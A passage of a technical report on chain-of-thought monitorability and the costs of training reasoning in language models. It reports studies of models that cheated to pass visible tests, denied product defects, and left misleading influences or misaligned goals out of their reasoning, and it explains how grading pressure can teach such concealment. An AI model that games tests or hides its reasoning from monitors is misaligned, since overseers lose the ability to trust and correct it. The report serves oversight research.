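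This was at least the second such accident at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that inspecting what the graders received in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. With 8% of samples affected, the chance of missing it would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error about 99% of the time. A better test for rare errors is to change the reasoning in many episodes, keep everything else the same and see whether the reward changes.

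### What OpenAI's evidence leaves open

Redwood Research staff also examined OpenAI's disclosure before publication, and their *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's main findings were that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on monitorability.

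This rules out a large effect, but a small bias can still matter when training is very long. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in one in a thousand of those, and the grader gave a lower score only then. It would then penalize 1.5 attempts in every 100,000. (The review's figure is ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over a huge training run, the model might learn not to mention such goals, while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

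OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than any of the released models had. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but grading may affect rare admissions of bad intent differently. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models, and personally estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of misalignment.

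Redwood thinks two other sources of pressure could easily matter more. One is supervised fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, since a model trained on reasoning that leaves things out may learn to leave them out too. Fixing the graders would not remove those omissions from the training data.

The other is spillover from graded outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways a grader that never sees the reasoning can still change it. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may also make its reasoning look safe. And because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

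Monitorability may also fall without any of these causes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes the drop to greater capability rather than to a change in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. If so, leaving the reasoning ungraded is not enough to keep it informative.

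### When answer-only training helps the monitor

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative even when the reward doesn't target informativeness. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used GRPO to train two small models that had already learned to write long reasoning, and rewarded only accuracy and format. The table shows the change in g-mean² for each type of training problem, averaged over both models and tests in science, programming and general knowledge.

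| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 updates | Further gain by update 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the first column shows the best of several noisy measurements. Still, most of the improvement came early, and it depended heavily on the training problems. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it substantially less monitorable on programming and sandbagging tests.

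Training on following instructions also helped when it came last. Models that first trained on the other three types and then on instructions reached peak scores of 0.639 and 0.566, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for models that never trained on instructions. But the models trained on instructions also had 1,200 updates instead of 800, which may explain part of the difference.

Better performance did not reliably bring better monitorability. Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. Surprisingly, models whose answers paid more attention to the reasoning tended to score lower. A model might therefore do well on hint tests by attending closely to the prompt and mentioning the hint, without using the reasoning to reach its answer. As a check, the researchers altered the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested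 whether the answer changed too. The results agreed well with the main score for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

Hard problems were much less useful for this purpose. After 400 updates on mathematics, the smaller model averaged 0.21 when trained on hard problems and 0.39 when trained on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that successes on the hard problems were too rare for training to produce a consistent way of reasoning.

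### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed a separate training stage to make reasoning more informative. It maximises the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. The model writes n reasoning paths for prompt x, each followed by an output. The reward for path z_i and output o_i is

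r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after its own path, and the second how likely it is on average after all n paths.

If there are four paths and a one-token output has a probability of 80% after its own path and 10% after each of the other three, the average is 27.5% and the reward is log(0.80/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after every path, the reward is zero, because knowing the path doesn't help predict the output.

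Anwar and colleagues cap the highest quarter of rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the less informative reasoning paths. They also penalise the model for changing what it outputs after a given path. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving harmless phrases a private meaning. The reward updates only the reasoning tokens, much as in the CoT Gradient method of Jia and colleagues, and the penalty updates only the output tokens.

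They tested the method on two models whose reasoning had already become misleading. One wrote programs that cheated to pass the visible tests, and the other, acting as a customer-support assistant, denied known product defects.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that were correct | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
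| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Defects that the assistant denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheats fell from roughly 85% of all programs to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less rather than because detection improved. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Longer reasoning alone did not explain the gain. When the researchers instead rewarded length and matched the average length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats, but false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of programs were correct.

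In a model that had learned to shorten its reasoning, the method also recovered 56% of the monitorability lost on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. The original loss was only 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

A 7B model that nobody had deliberately damaged also improved. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged equally over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning became shorter. It rose by about five points on two similar tests.

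A model could make its output easy to predict just by copying it into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues removed such copies and found that monitorability hardly changed. They have not yet established whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring.

### Which rewards put the reasoning at risk

The evidence is strongest against rewarding reasoning for looking safe, honest or agreeable. A model can earn that reward by leaving something out of its reasoning while behaving exactly as before. Showing the reasoning to a general preference model carries a similar risk, even if nobody intends to grade the reasoning.

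Rewarding correct steps is less likely to make the reasoning uninformative when the model needs to write those steps to get the answer, as in a long calculation or a proof, because leaving out a necessary step makes it less accurate. This protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing it down, and a grader that penalises every doubtful remark could still teach a model to hide its doubts. The accidental exposures are poor evidence on this point because they did not isolate grading for correctness.

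The objection to graded reasoning does not apply to step templates in a prompt, because the text is not rewarded. It does not apply directly to SFT on written solutions either, but reasoning that hides the shortcuts a model used is a bad training example, even if the model's answers are good.

The evidence also doesn't support banning every reward computed from the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that predicts the output, and Yu and colleagues reward reasoning that affects the answer or lets another model recover it. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning looks well-intentioned. A trainer who wants both correct steps and useful monitoring could grade steps only on problems like proofs, and hide the reasoning from graders in agent tasks, where misbehaviour is more likely.

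## What each approach costs

A reasoning method has four main costs: writing or grading the paths, generating teacher solutions or practice attempts, training, and the tokens that the model writes each time someone uses it. Developers pay the first three once, while the fourth recurs with every query:

total = preparation + training + (queries × tokens per query × price per token)

Preparation here includes a teacher's solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts during training, so published figures usually count them as training.

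### Human labels and automatic ones

Lightman and colleagues do not report what PRM800K cost. They collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and trained on about 800,000 of those labels, after removing quality checks and steps that labellers could not finish. Before the main phase, every labeller had to grade 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. If each label took 30 seconds and labour cost $20 an hour (both assumed), all the collected labels would have cost about $181,000, or 17 cents each.

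Labels from repeated completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, replace wages with computing. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) estimates the tokens this takes for one solution as

S × 8 × R / 2

where S is the number of steps, 8 the number of completions per step and R the length of a full solution. The division by 2 is there because later steps leave less to write. A solution with 10 steps and 500 tokens therefore takes 20,000 tokens to label. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that is 20 cents, or 2 cents per step, and a small open model would cost much less.

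Buying more labels does not always produce a better grader. In the same paper, a grader trained on 100,000 examples labelled by QwQ did better on ProcessBench than graders trained on 369,000 examples from PRM800K, which covers only 12,000 problems. A labelling budget is probably better spent on new problems than on more solutions to old ones.

Using a step grader to choose among finished solutions also increases the compute needed for every query. Picking the best of 64 solutions takes 64 times as many tokens as generating one, plus the tokens the grader uses.

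### Generating text and learning from it

Training on a small set of solutions costs very little. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their 32B model in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. Generating the traces with a teacher model took far more work, because they did it for all 59,029 questions before choosing 1,000. Assuming an average of 3,000 tokens per trace and a price of $10 per million tokens, the traces would have cost about $1,770, compared with about $14 for the training. The filter that removed easy questions didn't need the traces, so running it first would have saved more than half the cost of generating them.

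*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) measured the same imbalance for SFT on Qwen3-8B. Generating attempts took 1.58 GPU-hours, rewriting and checking them took 1.19, and training took 0.55.

Reinforcement learning is expensive mainly because the model has to generate many attempts. The table compares s1 with *DeepSeek-R1* and *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models. All costs are based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, although the chips differ.

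| Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| s1: SFT on 1,000 examples | 7 | $14 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B: extended reinforcement learning | 113,000 | $226,000 |

The three DeepSeek figures total $294,000. They cover only GPU time, so they exclude the work of the people who rewrote and checked solutions. They also exclude the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts cost roughly 4 cents. The 800,000 SFT examples cost little more than a cent each, but DeepSeek could make them that cheaply only after spending $202,000 on R1-Zero.

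A team also spends more than a single successful run requires. The Olmo team ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, and it lost at least a day of its first reinforcement learning runs to technical failures.

Direct comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning can exaggerate the difference in compute. In *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026), SFT took 0.67 to 1.5 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 92 to 108, but SFT trained only 16.5 million added parameters, while reinforcement learning updated all 4 billion. SFT also loses some of this advantage if it needs as many attempts as reinforcement learning, as in the matched runs by Hou and colleagues.

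### The price of a query

Providers bill reasoning as output, which at current prices costs five times as much per token as input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50 for a model released in September that can output up to 128,000 tokens, so the output for a response of that length would cost $6.40. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports prices of $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol.

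The price per token can be a poor guide to the price of an answer. OpenAI generally charges the same rates at every reasoning level, so a higher level costs more only because the model generates more tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 kept its predecessor's token prices but cost about twice as much to use because it generated far more tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. On one set of benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 used 81 million, but *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* puts the cost at $1,498 for Claude and $859 for GPT-5.1.

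A step template in the prompt adds input tokens to every query, at little cost. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, a 500-token template costs a tenth of a cent and pays for itself if it saves 100 output tokens. Once the provider has stored the template for reuse, it costs a tenth as much, and saving 10 output tokens is enough.

### A break-even example

Suppose a company wants to adapt a model to one kind of problem. It can reward correct answers and let the model choose its steps, or it can pay experts to write 5,000 short solutions at $10 each and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In this table, only the price per token comes from a source.

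| Input | Free-form steps | Supplied short paths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $100 | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Training | $10,000 | $100 | Assumed |
| Tokens per query | 12,000 | 4,000 | Assumed |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $10 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Accuracy | Same | Same | Assumed |

The short paths cost $40,000 more at the start and save 8,000 tokens, or 8 cents, on each query. The company recovers the difference after

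$40,000 / $0.08 = 500,000 queries

After a million queries, the free-form model has cost $130,100 and the model trained on supervised reasoning paths has cost $90,100. The break-even point falls to 100,000 queries if tokens cost $50 per million, and rises to 5 million queries if they cost $1 per million.

The result depends most on who writes the paths. If another model can write them for 10 cents each, preparation costs $500 and the short paths are cheaper from the first query. This comparison assumes that the short paths work as well as free-form reasoning.

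That is a large assumption. If the model trained on short paths gave five more wrong answers per hundred queries, and each one cost the company $2, the errors would cost 10 cents per query. That is more than the company would save on tokens, so it would never break even.

*Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can be lost without long reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length solved 73.3% of AIME problems, using 19,411 tokens on average. Its counterpart without long reasoning solved 50.0% with 6,490 tokens. After fine-tuning on concise solutions, the counterpart solved 46.7% with 7,730 tokens, so the supplied paths neither improved its accuracy nor reduced its token use.

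Combining both kinds of reasoning gave a better result. A small trained router sent a problem to the long-reasoning model only when a faster one seemed likely to fail. The combination solved 73.3% of the problems with 12,797 tokens, reducing token use by about a third.

### Why answer-only rewards lengthen reasoning

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model used 500 tokens or 20,000. If extra checking makes a correct answer even slightly more likely, training reinforces it, because the reward doesn't penalise length. This explains why reasoning gets longer on hard problems, but it also gets longer on problems the model already solves.

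*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) attributes this to training on hard problems. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always solves, so these should have no effect on length. But training on hard problems makes the model write "however" and "wait" more often. Because the model uses the same parameters for easy problems, these words appear there too, and each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

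The way training counts tokens can add to the effect. If every token in a batch has equal weight, a correct response of 10,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 1,000. Long wrong responses also count for more, so whether training lengthens or shortens responses depends on which ones tend to be correct. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, training lengthened them. Responses kept growing on problems the model had already solved, which the paper calls "length inertia". Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward.

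Some growth in response length has nothing to do with reasoning. When the format reward in *Ring-Zero* required markers only around the reasoning, the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. A stricter format reward, given only to responses that ended properly, fixed this.

Training doesn't always make responses longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank responses to almost nothing because the model could earn the reward with a short answer. Adding a reward for reasoning quality, with no length penalty, made responses grow without limit. A model whose reasoning is graded can therefore generate as many tokens as one left to reason freely.

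### When longer reasoning stops helping

Longer reasoning raises accuracy up to a point and can then lower it. Hwang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of this effect. Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy fell once chains passed a certain length. Hassid and colleagues sampled several chains for the same question and found that the shortest was often more reliable than the longest.

The errors in the second finding may cause the extra length, rather than the reverse, because a model that has gone wrong may write more while it tries to recover. Forcing a model to continue is a better test of whether length causes errors. When Muennighoff and colleagues did this by adding "Wait" to s1's reasoning, the gain levelled off by the sixth time, and doing it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. On that evidence, most of the extra tokens are wasted rather than harmful, but the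 user still pays for them.

### Ways to shorten it

The simplest way to control the length of reasoning is to limit it when the model is in use. Muennighoff and colleagues stop the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and make the model give its best answer so far. This guarantees a limit on the compute used for reasoning, but it doesn't teach the model to finish within that limit.

Reinforcement learning can teach it to. Three widely used methods apply the pressure in different ways:

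- ThinkPrune cuts off every training attempt at a fixed limit before checking the answer. An attempt that hasn't answered by then scores zero, while one that is already short gets no further push.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts α × |target − length| from the reward. If α is 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. Users can then choose their own target.
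- A group length penalty compares attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts have 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, their length scores are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5, which training multiplies by a chosen weight and adds to the reward. Wrong answers can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short.

A related penalty, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) credits to Arora and Zanette, compares each response's length with the average length of correct responses to the same problem, so reasoning can stay longer on hard problems than on easy ones.

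None of these methods estimates whether a particular problem needs more reasoning or less. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does so during training by sorting the attempts at each question by length and comparing the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. If three of the four longest attempts are correct but only one of the four shortest is, the reward favours longer attempts on that question. If the shorter half is more accurate, the reward favours shorter attempts, and if the halves are equally accurate, length does not affect the reward.

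Training on shorter paths has less predictable effects. After Hwang and colleagues cut the middle from their training traces, the model's responses became shorter where they had previously run past 15,000 tokens, but longer where they had been relatively short. The cut may therefore save the most tokens on the queries that previously used the most.

Distilled students can inherit the length of their teacher's solutions along with its methods. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens, and the programming examples average 7,436. A student trained on them learns to write at similar length. In experiments by Limozin and colleagues, Qwen picked up DeepSeek-R1's wordiness, and later reinforcement learning removed only part of it. A cheap set of teacher solutions can therefore lead to high running costs once many people use the student. Favoring questions with long traces, as s1 did, makes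 this more likely.

### What shorter reasoning does to oversight

Shortening the reasoning might remove the parts that a monitor needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (October 2026) by training three models on 2,223 competition problems. They used ThinkPrune, the group length penalty, and L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave 15 combinations of model and training setup.

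They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps someone predict the model's other answers. In one task, the model decides from a patient's description whether the patient has diabetes. Another model sees that answer and predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient, once with the reasoning and once without. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

(a with reasoning − a without) / (1 − a without)

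For Olmo 3 7B before the extra training, the reasoning raised correct predictions from 64.2% to 77.9%. That is 38.4% of the possible improvement.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
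| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but length was not the main reason. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score. For two of the models, the longest L1 target gave the lowest score of all.

The main reason was that the models became less consistent. Nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time, however good its reasoning is. Changes in consistency had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in the score, compared with 0.46 for changes in length. In the diabetes task, Olmo originally answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for nearly everyone else. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91% of responses for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels.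 Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor.

A fall in this score is therefore weaker evidence of misleading reasoning than it sounds, because an inconsistent model could explain each answer accurately and still score badly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did find some loss in the reasoning itself. When the second patient's details changed the model's answer, predictions made with the reasoning got worse by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

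Monitorability held up better. In one test, the model gave advice to a user whose opinions it could see, and a monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether those opinions had influenced the advice. A model can disclose that influence in one sentence, so short reasoning can still reveal it. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter.

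The second test added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the model's usual length, not on the number of tokens. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

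Heavily shortened reasoning hid the remark's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark. The monitor judged that it had ignored the remark in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds. Some models also became easier to mislead. After Olmo was trained with the group length penalty, a remark about what doctors most often diagnose swayed its answer 39% of the time, up from 25%.

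Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested small models on single questions. They could not test long agent tasks because even 32-billion-parameter models failed at them too often. Agents write the most tokens, so shortening their reasoning offers the largest savings, but this study does not show that doing so is safe.
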